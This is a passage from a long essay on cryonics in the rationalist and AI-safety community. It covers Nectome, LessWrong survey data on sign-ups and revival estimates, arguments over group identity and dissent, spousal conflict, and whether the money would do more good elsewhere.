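Nectome's co-founder Aurelia Song had developed the method with Gregory Fahy, the cryobiologist who had criticised Merkle's repair scheme. She spent the next several years adapting it for use after legal death, because the law did not let her begin sooner. Her animal experiments indicated that the brain's blood vessels stop letting the chemicals through properly about twelve minutes after the heart stops, so Nectome does not take emergency cases. Customers must be terminally ill, and they must travel to Oregon and die there with medical assistance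 while a surgical team waits in the next room.

Nectome began advance sales in 2026 at a full price of $250,000, with large discounts for early buyers, before it had preserved any customers. Song wrote on LessWrong that she expected the Brain Preservation Foundation, which had awarded her earlier work a prize, to certify the method for humans within the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which grew out of the philanthropy of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested $550,000 in Nectome and also funds AI-safety work. It invested after its co-founder Andrew Critch watched Song preserve a rat and took randomly chosen slices of the brain away for examination. The investment doesn't show that Tallinn or Critch has arranged to be preserved.

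### The people who said no

Refusals are much less well documented. The clearest comes from Michael Vassar, whom GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) identifies as the Singularity Institute's president. In January 2010, he asked Alicorn to pay for his preservation because his own budget was going to existential risk. He evidently saw some value in cryonics, since he was willing to let someone else buy it for him, but he thought his own money would do more good elsewhere.

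This is a respectable reason, though the amount of money may have been small. Yudkowsky's fees and insurance came to $300 a year, which would not have paid for much AI research. An older person, or one who wanted Alcor's standby team, would have paid several times as much. Vassar may also have signed up since.

Ken Hayworth, who studies brains rather than AI, is the best-known person to have let a cryonics membership lapse. He left Alcor and objects to the quality of conventional preservation, but he told MIT Technology Review that if he were terminally ill he would probably choose Nectome's method. He also thought Nectome might already have gone too far by taking deposits, because it could look as if the company was enticing people to kill themselves.

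Vassar's remark is on record only because he was bargaining with someone in a comment thread. Researchers who never considered cryonics, or who lost interest in it, had no reason to write about it, and journalists had little reason to ask them because not signing up isn't news.

### Names without a denominator

The 38 living people on Wikipedia's list are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 4,200 people signed up worldwide. They are listed because they were prominent, their plans became public and an editor found a reference. Nobody keeps a matching list of prominent people who have no such plans. The Oxford reports have the same gap, since neither gives the number of people at the institute who had made no arrangements.

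About one person in two million worldwide is signed up for cryonics, so three at any one research institute is remarkable. But to judge whether signing up was usual there, we would need to know about everybody else.

A fairer test is to choose the group first and then look for contracts. The Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the blog Overcoming Bias had five founders: Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins, Bostrom and Hanson. At least three have signed up, and the Atkinses' status is unclear. Even if neither of them has a contract, three out of five is a very high rate. The choice of organisations is slightly biased, though, because all three are prominent in the history of cryonics as well as AI safety. There is much less evidence about funders. Thiel is the only one confirmed here as a member, and he doubts that cryonics works.

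We can't apply the founders' rate to the people who work on AI safety today. All the founders known to have signed up had been on the Extropian list, where most people who commented on cryonics approved of it. Someone who joined a government institute or a company's safety team in the 2020s may never have heard of the Extropians. Alcor's membership doesn't suggest that many newcomers have signed up either. Saul put it at 974 in June 2013, and the newest figure is 1,442. That is a net gain of fewer than 500 people while AI safety grew from a handful of small groups into a profession, and most of the new members presumably have nothing to do with AI.

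## How many rationalists signed up, and what did they believe?

Surveys of LessWrong readers count the people who decided against cryonics as well as those who signed up. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, ran the first survey in 2009 and again every year from 2011 to 2014, always asking about cryonics. Of the 166 people who answered in 2009, three had signed up. This surprised Alexander, because support had seemed overwhelming whenever anyone mentioned cryonics.

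Few of the people who answered these surveys worked on AI. In 2013 only 47 of the 1,636 respondents did, and 14 per cent of respondents thought that AI was the likeliest cause of a catastrophe that would kill most of humanity. Nearly nine in ten respondents were male, 40 per cent were students, and their average age was 27. So the figures describe the readership around early AI safety, and we can't assume that its researchers signed up for cryonics at the same rate.

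| Year | Respondents | Signed up | Share of all respondents | Mean estimate of revival | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 3 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 10% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 47 | 4.3% | 21.1% | 10% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 44 | 3.7% | 18.5% | 8% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 66 | 4.0% | 22.8% | 10% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 64 | 4.3% | 22.3% | 10% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 48 | 1.6% | 21.2% | 10% |

These are unchecked, anonymous self-reports, and in at least some years the "yes" option also covered people who were still finishing the paperwork. The true number with a contract and funding is probably a little lower.

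The drop in 2016 is partly due to who answered. A user called ingres ran that year's survey and aimed it at the "diaspora", people who had moved from LessWrong to other blogs and forums. Nearly half of the respondents skipped the cryonics question. Of those who answered it, 2.9 per cent had signed up, according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The number of people signed up also fell, from 64 to 48, which a wider audience can't explain. Some of them had probably stopped taking the survey.

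### What the estimates measure

The last two columns should be read with the survey question's wording in mind. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* gives the 2014 wording. Respondents estimated the chance that "an average person cryonically frozen today will be successfully restored to life" one day, "conditional on no global catastrophe destroying civilization before then".

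The final condition matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI, because it excludes the risk that a catastrophe ends civilisation first. Someone who answers 10 per cent, but thinks civilisation has only an even chance of lasting until revival is possible, has an overall estimate of 5 per cent, and that is the figure they need when deciding whether to pay. In 2011 readers complained that the question didn't say whether to count such catastrophes. One was almost certain that cryonics works in principle but had answered about 3 per cent, because so much else could go wrong. By 2013 the question included the condition, yet the average hardly changed, perhaps because most people had been ignoring catastrophes already.

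The question is also about the average patient frozen today, and that average includes people the standby team reached too late. A healthy 25-year-old could reasonably give a higher estimate for their own chances, since preservation may improve before they need it.

The mean is about twice the median because a minority of optimists pull it up. In the surveys up to 2014, a quarter of the estimates were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 30 per cent or higher. Rationalists did not agree on the odds, though the typical reader clearly expected cryonics to fail.

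### Why did the doubters sign up?

Alexander separated newcomers from long-standing members in the 2012 results and found that newcomers thought revival more likely. Yet none of them had signed up, while about a sixth of the long-standing members had. The 2013 results showed the same pattern. Newcomers put the chance of revival at 21 per cent on average, and again none had signed up. Experienced members put it at 15 per cent, and 13 per cent of them had signed up. Nearly half of the newcomers ruled out signing up, compared with a quarter of the experienced members.

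This pattern is surprising because belief and sign-ups would usually be expected to rise together. When a similar pattern appeared in the 2011 data, one reader said that of the four possible combinations of more or less belief with more or fewer sign-ups, this was the one he would have expected least.

Alexander's explanation was that experienced members were more willing to act on long odds. Someone who hears that cryonics has a 15 per cent chance of working may reject it because it will probably fail, while someone used to thinking about expected value would multiply the 15 per cent by the worth of a second life and compare the result with the insurance premium. Alexander suspected that time on LessWrong taught people to do this. He had not signed up himself, and he said his argument didn't depend on whether signing up was a good idea.

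There are more ordinary explanations. Signing up takes money and months of paperwork, so we should expect few newcomers to the site, many of them students, to have done it. Longtime LessWrong users may also have been different from the start. The early readers came from Overcoming Bias and may have included more committed transhumanists with scientific training, whereas by 2013 about a quarter of respondents had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan-fiction novel. Alexander conceded that the figures would look the same if veterans objected to death more strongly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following the same people for several years, which the surveys did not do.

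The evidence for the gap in belief is also much weaker than the evidence for the gap in sign-ups. Alexander called the 2013 difference only marginally significant. In 2009, people who had been in the community longer were more likely to believe in cryonics. In 2011 they were less likely to, mainly because fewer of them gave estimates above 50 per cent. In 2012 Alexander found no correlation between time in the community and belief in cryonics, even though comparing newcomers with veterans did show one. Since the direction of the gap changed between 2009 and 2011, it may not need a theory about rationality to explain it.

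Mitchell Porter, another reader, objected that the averages combined veterans who had signed up with veterans who hadn't. He pointed out that in the public data for 2013, the first group gave revival a 26 per cent chance on average and the second gave it 12 per cent. The impression that veterans paid for cryonics despite doubting it more than newcomers did was largely a product of the averaging.

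Porter's figures come from only 18 members and 105 non-members, but the gap is wide and in the direction common sense predicts. That is enough to reject the paradox as Alexander stated it, but not his whole idea, because people who put the chance at one in four still expect cryonics to fail, and many optimistic newcomers hadn't signed up. The 2016 answers show a similar pattern. Asked whether cryonics as Alcor and the Cryonics Institute practised it at the time would work, 106 people said yes, and only 14 of them were members. The other 34 of the 48 members did not say yes, so most people with a contract were not confident that it would work.

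### Gwern's pooled data

To try to settle the matter with more data, the pseudonymous researcher Gwern combined the surveys from 2009 to 2014 in *LessWrong and cryonics*. Dropping people who said they had answered an earlier survey left 3,920 responses. About 36 per cent lacked an answer to at least one of the three relevant questions, so the correlations rest on roughly 2,500 people.

Gwern ranked the answers about cryonics status from not wanting to sign up, through considering it and intending to do it, to being a member. Gwern measured experience by karma, the points LessWrong users award to each other's posts and comments. Time in the community would have been a better measure, but people had typed it in so many formats that the data were unusable.

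Status and estimated probability correlated at 0.27, status and karma at 0.06, and estimated probability and karma at −0.04. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Estimated probability accounts for about 7.5 per cent of the variation in status. Karma accounts for about a third of 1 per cent of the variation in status, and even less of the variation in estimated probability.

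The correlations run in the same directions Alexander saw. Readers with more karma were more committed to cryonics but believed in it slightly less. Both correlations are tiny, so a reader's karma barely predicts whether they wanted to be frozen.

Alexander's comparison could still hold, because he looked at the two ends of the range, and a real difference there can produce a weak correlation across all respondents. Karma is also a crude measure. Half of the respondents who reported their karma had none, while one had 15,000. Gwern thought this lopsidedness helped explain the weak results and then compressed the scale.

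On the adjusted graph, estimates varied widely among people with little karma and much less among people with a lot. Gwern read them as converging on about 12 per cent, although the log-odds figure in the essay converts to something closer to 8. The narrower spread among veterans counts somewhat against Porter, because if they were split between optimists who join and pessimists who don't, their estimates should vary more than other people's. Gwern couldn't tell from the graph whether high-karma users with higher estimates were more likely to have signed up. The essay sets out two statistical models, one in which experience affects sign-ups only through belief and one in which it also has a direct effect, but doesn't report which fits better.

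Other opinions predicted belief in cryonics better than karma did. In 2014, people's estimates for cryonics correlated at 0.48 with their estimates of the chance that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000, and at 0.22 with how highly they rated MIRI's mission. The second correlation is real but weak, and many readers must have accepted one idea without the other.

### Those who meant to sign up

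The surveys are the best available measure of cryocrastination. In 2013, 66 respondents were members, while 265 said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it. Another 119 would have liked to but said that cryonics was unavailable where they lived. Members therefore made up about 15 per cent of those who had signed up or wanted to, compared with 13 per cent in 2012, 14 per cent in 2014 and 9 per cent in 2016. Yudkowsky's guess that at most one in ten finish the paperwork was roughly right, at least for his own readers.

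In 2016 respondents could also answer that they couldn't afford cryonics, and 229 did, more than the 180 who said they hadn't got around to signing up. Some of the people who said in earlier surveys that they hadn't got around to it were probably short of money too. The largest group in every survey was the people still considering cryonics, who were well over half of the respondents in 2009 and a third of those who answered in 2016.

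People who put off signing up seem to have more faith in cryonics than people who have joined. The table compares the median estimates of the experienced members in the 2013 data with those of everyone in the 2023 survey.

| Status | Experienced members, 2013 | All respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 21.5% | 17.5% |
| Would like to, but haven't | 25% | 30% |
| Considering it | 5% | 10% |
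| Not interested | 1% | 5% |

The 2013 groups had between 18 and 44 people each, so the small gap in the top two rows would mean little on its own, but a larger gap appeared ten years later. One reader suggested that procrastinators overstate the odds to get themselves to act. People who do sign up may also become less hopeful as they learn more about the organisations and the biology. Age may also contribute, because younger people tend to be more optimistic and have had less time and money to sign up. In the 2014 data, the Brain Preservation Foundation found a median estimate of 12 per cent among respondents under 26 and 7 per cent among those over 26.

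In 2023 the median person with no interest in cryonics (bottom row) gave it a 5 per cent chance of working, assuming no catastrophe. Hanson thought it worth buying at that figure. Some of these people would fall below his threshold after allowing for catastrophes, but many people evidently turn cryonics down for reasons other than thinking it impossible.

A 2021 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, gives some idea of those reasons. About half of the respondents worried about being revived in a bad state or situation, and they were more likely than the others to say they would be keener if their closest friends and family signed up. People whose main objection was religious, or who thought cryonics selfish, were the least interested. People who worried about the cost, the logistics, being ostracised or the organisations failing were the most interested, perhaps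 because people think about practical problems only once they are seriously tempted to sign up. Members also scored higher than non-members on questions about the biology of freezing, so they don't seem to have joined out of ignorance.

### How unusual is 1.8 per cent?

LessWrong readers were obviously more likely than other people to sign up, but it is easy to exaggerate by how much. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counts 47 people who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, among 2,565 respondents. It puts the worldwide total at about 2,500 and calculates a "50,000-fold enrichment" over the expected level. (It describes the 47 as 1.8 per cent of the world's members. They were in fact 1.8 per cent of the respondents, and by coincidence the two totals are almost the same size.)

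The arithmetic is right. The world had about 7.4 billion people in 2016, so 2,500 members is about one person in three million. Among the respondents, one in 55 had signed up, about 54,000 times the worldwide rate.

Americans are a fairer comparison than the world's population, most of whom have no cryonics organisation nearby, have no spare money for cryonics and have never read a blog in English. If all 2,500 members had lived in the United States, the rate there would have been about one in 130,000, and the LessWrong rate would have been about 2,400 times as high, a smaller gap than in the worldwide comparison. Comparing the respondents only with young, non-religious American men who work with computers would narrow the gap further, but nobody knows by how much because cryonics members in that group have not been counted.

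The respondents also chose to take part, and a person who has paid to be frozen has an obvious reason to finish a long survey that asks about cryonics. A deliberately harsh assumption is that every cryonics member among the readers answered, and that there were ten times as many readers as respondents. The rate would then be less than 0.2 per cent, which is still about 240 times the rate among Americans.

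A more serious problem is that some people, like some of the Extropians, must have already been keen on cryonics when they arrived. LessWrong was one of the best places for a cryonicist to find sympathetic company. The ratio measures how concentrated cryonics members were among the respondents, but doesn't show how many of them LessWrong persuaded.

In the same survey, 252 of 1,766 people (14 per cent) named LessWrong's interest in cryonics as one of their main frustrations with the site, about five times the number who were cryonics members. The Brain Preservation Foundation found that people who worked with computers were more interested in cryonics than people in biology, neuroscience or statistics. Higher earners were slightly less interested than others, so although the price stops some people from joining, having more money doesn't seem to make people want to join.

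### LessWrong's share of Alcor's recruits

Yudkowsky claimed that LessWrong turned people into cryonicists rather than only attracting existing ones. He made the claim in a LessWrong comment while arguing with Mike Darwin about why people refuse cryonics. He wrote that, if he correctly remembered a recent phone call about Alcor's sign-ups that year, around a quarter of them, or perhaps half, came from readers of LessWrong and his other writing. He concluded that the best way to recruit people was to train them in "advanced sanity techniques", and that nothing else cryonicists had tried, including television advertisements, had ever really worked.

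This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky didn't say who had called and his two figures differ by a factor of two. Alcor's published membership totals can't settle the question, because they don't show how people heard of the organisation.

The claim is plausible, though, because the numbers were small. Alcor had 974 members in June 2013 and 1,062 when Gwern wrote *LessWrong and cryonics*, some time after the 2014 survey. At that rate, a quarter of one year's new members might have been only ten or twenty people. That many could easily have come from LessWrong, whose surveys found 47 cryonics members in 2011 and 66 in 2013, although some of those belonged to the Cryonics Institute and others may have joined before they read the site.

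Even if the figure is right, it doesn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion about sanity. A reader offered several other explanations. Yudkowsky's followers were mostly technophiles who expected a Singularity, so they already had reasons to think the future would be worth seeing. Unlike almost everyone else, they had also heard the arguments for cryonics from intelligent people who took them seriously. And they belonged to perhaps the only community outside cryonics itself whose most admired members had signed up, and where people who hadn't were often asked why.

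## Did signing up become a mark of belonging?

When people in a community keep asking each other why they haven't signed up for cryonics, the contract may have become an **identity marker** as well as a medical precaution. An identity marker is a visible act that requires some sacrifice, and members of a group use it to recognise one another and judge outsiders. A regimental tattoo is a simple example because it is painful, visible and deliberate.

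Cryonics certainly costs enough. In *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, Mike Darwin adds up insurance, dues and the expenses at the end of life, counts what the money could have earned elsewhere, and guesses that whole-body preservation costs someone who joins Alcor at 35 between $500,000 and $750,000. He adds ridicule, isolation and trouble at home to the bill. But dental implants are expensive too, and they don't make anyone a member of anything. If signing up really was an identity marker among rationalists, we should find that:

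- established members have usually signed up
- they let one another know about it
- they think better of people who sign up, or at least approve, and worse of people who don't
- anyone who argues against it in public pays a price
- outsiders use it to pick out the group

### Who had a contract, and who could tell?

Established LessWrong readers were much more likely than newcomers to have signed up for cryonics, which fits the idea that signing up became a mark of belonging. But in 2013 only 13 per cent of established readers had signed up, and doing so was the norm only among the founders.

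In Clearer Thinking's *Freezing to (not) death* (2021), the podcast host Spencer Greenberg reports asking his Twitter followers whether they would sign up for cryonics if it were free and took only a ten-minute form. Many of his followers are rationalists or effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He found that 75 per cent said yes and 11 per cent said no. If a contract had brought them much standing among their friends, they would have had another reason to accept the price and paperwork, but this evidently hasn't been enough to get most people who like the idea of cryonics to sign up.

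A contract is also hard for others to see. Members can wear a bracelet, as Merkle did, but it is mainly meant to tell a hospital whom to call. In an online argument about whether altruists should pay for cryonics, one defender imagined a man who wears a cryonics necklace as a reminder to himself and a signal of allegiance to others who see death as a horror. Readers would presumably have recognised his motive.

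Gatherings and parties make signing up more sociable. Older cryonicists paid for young people to travel to a gathering in Florida in 2010, so attending didn't show much commitment, but it did put them among others who had signed up. The group was not a gathering of rationalists, and many had found Alcor by looking up cryonics after seeing something about it on television or in a film.

An undated LessWrong invitation, *Come to sign up for cryonics!*, comes closer to a group ritual. The host proposes to sign everyone up in a single evening, because otherwise they will keep procrastinating, and asks guests to "Bring food! Especially frozen." Making it easier to sign up also makes signing up a poorer test of devotion. A single evening is optimistic, though. Max Marty, an Alcor member who was Greenberg's guest on Clearer Thinking, says that the life insurance alone can take weeks, because the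 insurer usually wants a blood sample.

Alicorn, who had asked in 2010 for friends who were signed up, eventually signed up herself. She explained on LessWrong that she had "blatantly" substituted Yudkowsky's judgment for her own and chosen the same provider. A reader accused her of doing it mainly to show allegiance. He thought the best age to sign up was 45 or 50, and that copying the most important person in the community made more sense as a bid for status than as a medical decision.

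Alicorn answered that she had wanted cryonics anyway, knew how easily people neglect it, and couldn't tell the providers apart. She compared herself to a guest who lets someone who knows what's in the fridge recommend the pasta. That is a reasonable way to choose between two organisations, but the accusation is hard to settle because trusting a person's judgment and wanting their approval can lead to the same choice.

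### Judging people by what they find obvious

Yudkowsky judged people by their reactions to unpopular ideas, and he explained how in two posts written a month apart. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (December 2009), he guesses that people who hold one unpopular view tend to hold others, either because they enjoy being contrary or because they reason well enough to see where the majority is wrong. To find the good reasoners, he suggests checking who correctly answers a few controversial questions whose answers are certain, then looking at what else those people believe.

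His certainties included atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. If the people who passed also believed in cold fusion, he would look into it.

Cryonics wasn't one of the test questions. Yudkowsky lists it with religion and diet as a subject on which the majority is badly wrong, but says it isn't a "slam-dunk" because it depends on values and on guesses about society. In his last sentence, he writes that people are informally using his method when they notice how many smart-seeming people give cryonics better odds than the public does. So he inferred that cryonics was promising partly from who believed in it, which is nearly the reverse of using belief in cryonics to test people.

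A commenter warned that Yudkowsky's post would encourage "rationalist posers" to profess the right opinions. The reply was that nobody would use those questions to poll LessWrong readers, and someone then asked whether Yudkowsky was keeping other questions in reserve. The warning was fair, because opinions are easy to profess. A funded cryonics contract would be much harder to fake, but Yudkowsky didn't suggest using one as a test. His method is also circular, whatever questions he chooses. The answers he calls certain are his own, so people pass by agreeing with him. Another commenter pointed out that physicists who understand the mathematics still disagree about many-worlds.

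*That Magical Click* (January 2010) centres on cryonics. In it, Yudkowsky recounts telling a woman at the Florida gathering that there is no magic in our universe. She objected that science doesn't understand everything. He wearily began to explain that ignorance is a fact about us, not the world, but she understood at once and interrupted to say that, in that case, the idea of magic wasn't even consistent.

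He calls this a "click", which he defines as following a very short chain of reasoning that most minds wander away from. Cryonics seemed to him full of people who click. He writes that even an eight-year-old can see that freezing a sandwich doesn't destroy it and that cremating it does. He thought people who click on one idea were more likely to click on another. He also says he was once unwilling to trust believers in the Singularity who hadn't clicked on it.

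This is the best evidence that reactions to such ideas affected whom Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, trusted. It is much weaker as a theory of good judgment. Everyone he met in Florida was there because of cryonics, so he was bound to find people who had taken to it easily. The definition also assumes that the short chain of reasoning reaches the right conclusion. A child who sees that the sandwich survives has not thought about ice crystals in a brain, and people who take instantly to homeopathy presumably feel a click too. Yudkowsky says he would be less confident if he couldn't also answer the objections at length, so his confidence depends mostly on the arguments.

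Yudkowsky named Michael Vassar as a "superclicker", a rare person who sees the point of nearly everything, in the same month that Vassar was asking Alicorn to pay for his preservation. If Yudkowsky treated anything as a mark of belonging, it was understanding the argument for cryonics rather than signing up.

Opinions about death could also be a way of showing off. In *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (September 2010), Scott Alexander observes that anyone can see why death is bad, but that it takes a subtle mind to notice its small benefits, such as room for a new generation. Pointing them out can signal intelligence, though not very reliably once other people have heard the point. Someone who has heard the clever defence of death and still thinks death is bad can then feel even cleverer, without having to sign up for cryonics.

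### Was it safe to disagree?

In May 2010 Will Newsome, an intern at Yudkowsky's institute, complained on LessWrong about the pressure to approve of cryonics. In his post, "Abnormal Cryonics", he wrote that readers had begun to treat signing up as obviously correct, much as they would treat belief in continental drift, and that he found this "mildly disturbing". He did not dispute that cryonics might work, but he doubted that it was obviously the best use of a person's time and money. He also thought that ostracising people who weren't convinced did nothing to make them more rational.

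Newsome said "obviously correct" could mean either that signing up is the best choice given our current uncertainty, or that we would still endorse it after thinking everything through, including what we really value. He was mainly attacking the second claim, since nobody has done that much thinking. He also worried that cryonics was becoming a matter of "we are right and you are wrong", without anyone saying who "we" were.

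The complaint is evidence that some readers were using cryonics to sort people, but its reception suggests that they hadn't prevailed. Two other members of the community helped him write it, and a list of links under *Normal Cryonics* gives it 79 points from readers' votes, ten fewer than "That Magical Click". LessWrong's *Contrarianism* page gives "The Correct Contrarian Cluster" 67. These totals have built up over years and don't show who agreed with whom, but a group that punished dissent would be unlikely to give it about as many points as posts expressing the orthodox view.

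In a footnote, however, Newsome agreed that the usual attitude to cryonics shows that "people are crazy and the world is mad", a phrase Yudkowsky used in both of his posts. Newsome's reason was that nearly everyone rejects cryonics without thinking about it, which would be a mistake even if they were right to reject it. He was defending people who decline cryonics after considering it, a small minority of those who decline.

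Two years later, Yudkowsky himself warned against the habit. *Firewalling the Optimal from the Rational* (October 2012) opens with a story about the novelist Ayn Rand, who decided that she and a friend could never be soulmates after the friend praised Richard Strauss's music. Yudkowsky wanted LessWrong to avoid "membership tests" of this kind, especially unspoken ones. He argued that a rationality community should define itself by its methods of thinking, not by conclusions that many members happen to share.

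He didn't mind members copying one another. When he saw two friends in five-toed shoes, he bought a pair, found that they didn't work for him, and went back to his trainers. But he objected to deciding that somebody couldn't be a real member without eating beef liver, taking potassium or believing in many-worlds. Although many-worlds had been one of the certainties he used to pick out good reasoners in 2009, he now wrote that someone who understood the methods and came to a different conclusion should be welcome.

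He never mentions cryonics in the post, though it fits his description of a conclusion that members share. He does draw on one part of his case for it, the claim that personal identity doesn't follow individual particles. If somebody believes that it does, he writes, you would expect to find a flaw in their reasoning eventually. He groups that belief with Mormonism, but hesitates to treat even these as warning signs, since Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate known for his work on reasoning about probability, is an Orthodox Jew.

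More recent dissent has met with little hostility. *I will not sign up for cryonics*, an undated LessWrong post, is by a man who could afford $30 a month for Alcor to preserve his head but sees no difference between dying in 60 years and dying in 10,000. Commenters criticized his argument without attacking him personally. One asked what difference it would then make if he died that afternoon. Another, who said his own preferred lifespan was "more", had no plans to sign up either.

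Marty remembers things differently. He told Clearer Thinking that some communities, which he didn't name, have "almost the opposite stigma", and their members wonder what is wrong with anyone who hasn't signed up. He lived in the San Francisco Bay Area for ten years and runs a large online group for cryonicists, so he has met more cryonicists than most people. Both accounts could be true if the pressure comes from particular circles of friends and rarely appears in public threads.

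### How it looked from outside

Critics and uneasy readers used cryonics to identify the group. One list of reasons LessWrong might look like a cult mentioned "kooky things" such as cryonics and polyamory, and someone replied that only a fairly small subset of members had signed up for cryonics. Another reader, writing questions to detect messianic groupthink around Yudkowsky, listed signing up for cryonics first, before donating aggressively to his institute.

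A long-standing contributor who felt like an outsider compared signing up to being born again. Many people accept Christianity, or accept that the mind is just the brain, without letting it change how they live, and then a few of them start to act on it. This is close to Yudkowsky's own best guess about the click, which was that clicky people lack the knack of keeping their beliefs in separate compartments. He thought of this behaviour as sanity, though it looked like conversion to the contributor.

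*An Outside View on Less Wrong's Advice* (July 2011) attributes the unease to a learned defence. People learn to recognise and shun groups that spread ideas in a suspicious way, and they experience this defence as a creepy feeling. In the comments, someone who went to meetings in Mountain View asked where the boasting about getting smarter, richer and sexier was supposed to be happening. The reply mentioned drugs to improve thinking, start-ups and pick-up artistry. On this account, cryonics was at most one of several causes of the unease. The 14 per cent of respondents who named cryonics among their frustrations with the site in 2016 were complaining about the site's interest in it, and nobody asked them whether they had felt pressure to join.

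One reader thought critics would accuse LessWrong's members of not acting on their beliefs if few signed up, and call them a cult if many did. Another reader replied that both criticisms could be fair. For example, if a group's beliefs imply that the sun goes round the earth, members who deny it are inconsistent and members who accept it are wrong. The reply is logically sound, but LessWrong's members shared no belief that implied signing up, because they disagreed widely about the odds.

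### Husbands and wives

Cryonics caused conflict between some cryonicists and their partners. Mike Darwin, Chana de Wolf and Aschwin de Wolf wrote an essay on what they called the "hostile wife phenomenon", which Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. They knew prominent cryonicists who hid their activities from their wives, and others who gave up cryonics when forced to choose between it and their relationship. They also knew men who wanted to sign up but met resistance from a wife or girlfriend, and wrote that these men "face certain death" as a result.

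The three authors know the cryonics world well, and there is no reason to doubt their cases. But these can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out couples who agree about cryonics. About half of the women Yudkowsky met in Florida were there as part of a couple. Most cryonicists are also men, so most of their partners are women, and hostile wives would outnumber hostile husbands even if both sexes disliked cryonics equally. Some of the men may have used their wives as an excuse, as Frederik Pohl used the expense. The phrase "certain death" also implies that the wife is responsible for a loss that, by most LessWrong readers' estimates, would probably have happened anyway.

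The essay startled Caplan, although he had already argued that men buy insurance largely to avoid their wives' scorn. His theory may explain part of the hostility, because a cryonicist's life insurance pays Alcor instead of his widow, who would normally receive the money.

The best-known case is Robin Hanson's. In July 2010 *The New York Times Magazine* published Kerry Howley's profile of his marriage to Peggy, who constantly sees patients die in her hospice work. Her main objection was to ask why she of all people should deserve to escape death. Bryan Caplan, discussing the profile on Econlib (2010), found this objection hard to understand. He answered that merit is irrelevant, and that if you could save one ordinary person from a mass execution by pressing a button, you should press it.

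He is right that nobody has to earn a rescue, but his button is free and always works, unlike cryonics. Peggy may also have meant something else. She spends her days helping others accept death, and could well have felt that her husband was asking to be exempt from it.

Caplan also gave Peggy more support than he seems to have noticed, because by his own figures she was right to object. He wrote that cryonics would be an undue burden on the family if it had a 5 per cent chance of producing a computer simulation of Robin but only a one-in-a-million chance of reviving the man himself. Hanson hopes to come back as an upload, and Caplan had already put the chance of physical revival at less than one in a million.

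A hostile spouse can also be a practical problem. Alcor's team needs to reach the patient quickly, which is much easier if the person at the bedside cooperates, and relatives have sometimes prevented a preservation. One reader of the profile thought this badly damaged the case for signing up, since the odds were already poor. Another pointed out that if revival has a 20 per cent chance and the family has a 5 per cent chance of blocking the procedure, the overall chance falls only to 19 per cent.

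Families may be harder on cryonics than on stranger hopes. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, suggests in a post about British Columbia's ban on selling cryonics that people indulge odd religious views more readily than odd secular ones, and that cryonics suffers because it offers an afterlife without a religion. Whatever the reason, the husbands who hid their plans from the people who saw them every day are poor evidence that signing up was a mark of belonging.

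### Did cryonics embarrass the AI-risk cause?

Yudkowsky's institute was trying to persuade donors and academics that AI might wipe out humanity, an idea most of them already found strange. In 2010, LessWrong readers argued about whether the institute's association with cryonics made this harder. Yudkowsky's remark that parents who don't sign their children up for cryonics are "lousy" was an obvious example of what might put people off.

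One reader defended the remark as "not just correct but trivial", arguing that it followed from Yudkowsky's beliefs that cryonics had a good chance of working and that other people ought to see this. The reader admired him for announcing it. Someone who also favoured signing children up replied that whether parents do so is almost no evidence of how well they treat their children in other ways, which is what "lousy parent" ought to mean. A third reader saw a huge gap between doing your children a great disservice and being a lousy parent. Defending the logic doesn't answer the worry about reputation, because a stranger who has just been insulted is unlikely to work through the premises or stay for the argument about AI.

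Critics could also turn the method of "The Correct Contrarian Cluster" against its author. Yudkowsky had hoped that sound views on certain questions would identify people worth trusting on others. Scott Alexander's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, on Slate Star Codex, replies to a critic who thought Yudkowsky's own views on such questions were unsound and therefore trusted his judgment less. Alexander counts four charges, on many-worlds, philosophy, cryonics and diet, and three of these subjects appear in Yudkowsky's post.

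Yudkowsky had written in 2009 that cryonics was no slam-dunk, so the charge that he is certain it will work is wrong. The mistake is easy to make, though, because he also tells parents that he doesn't believe in their excuses.

Nobody seems to have shown that cryonics lost the institute a particular donor or ally. It may have helped with some, such as Peter Thiel, since a funder who already liked one unpopular idea from this circle may have been more willing to listen to another. The people it put off were most likely those who read about cryonics, left the page and never said why, and a survey of LessWrong readers could not find them.

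### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Other critics granted that cryonics might work but objected to the expense. In the discussion of Newsome's post, a reader pointed out that Alcor charged $150,000 to preserve a whole body, while the Singularity Institute ran on about $500,000 a year, so preserving three or four people cost as much as a year of work that might save everybody. Another reader agreed and added that because insurers take a profit, members would probably do more good by giving their premiums directly to the institute.

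That comparison of totals is fair, but members pay in instalments. At the $300 a year that Yudkowsky was paying, the institute would have needed payments from nearly 1,700 cryonicists to cover its budget, and only about 1,400 people in the world had signed up. Older members and Alcor's members paid more, so the sum wasn't trivial, but it was too small for cryonics to have been a serious drain on AI safety.

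Effective altruists made the argument more precisely. One of them compared cryonics with the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell then estimated could prevent a death for $2,500, or provide an extra year of life for under $100. Preserving a head cost about $80,000. To match the malaria charity, cryonics would have to provide 800 extra years on average, for example through a 10 per cent chance of living another 8,000.

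Enthusiasts do talk about such lifespans, so the figures alone won't dissuade them. The same writer's deeper objection was that a future society able to revive people could probably also create as many new people as its resources allowed, so a revived patient might just take somebody else's place. Cryonics would then change who was alive without adding to the number of good lives. Another participant replied that people aren't interchangeable, because they hate the prospect of dying, and that one life of 100 years is better than two of 50.

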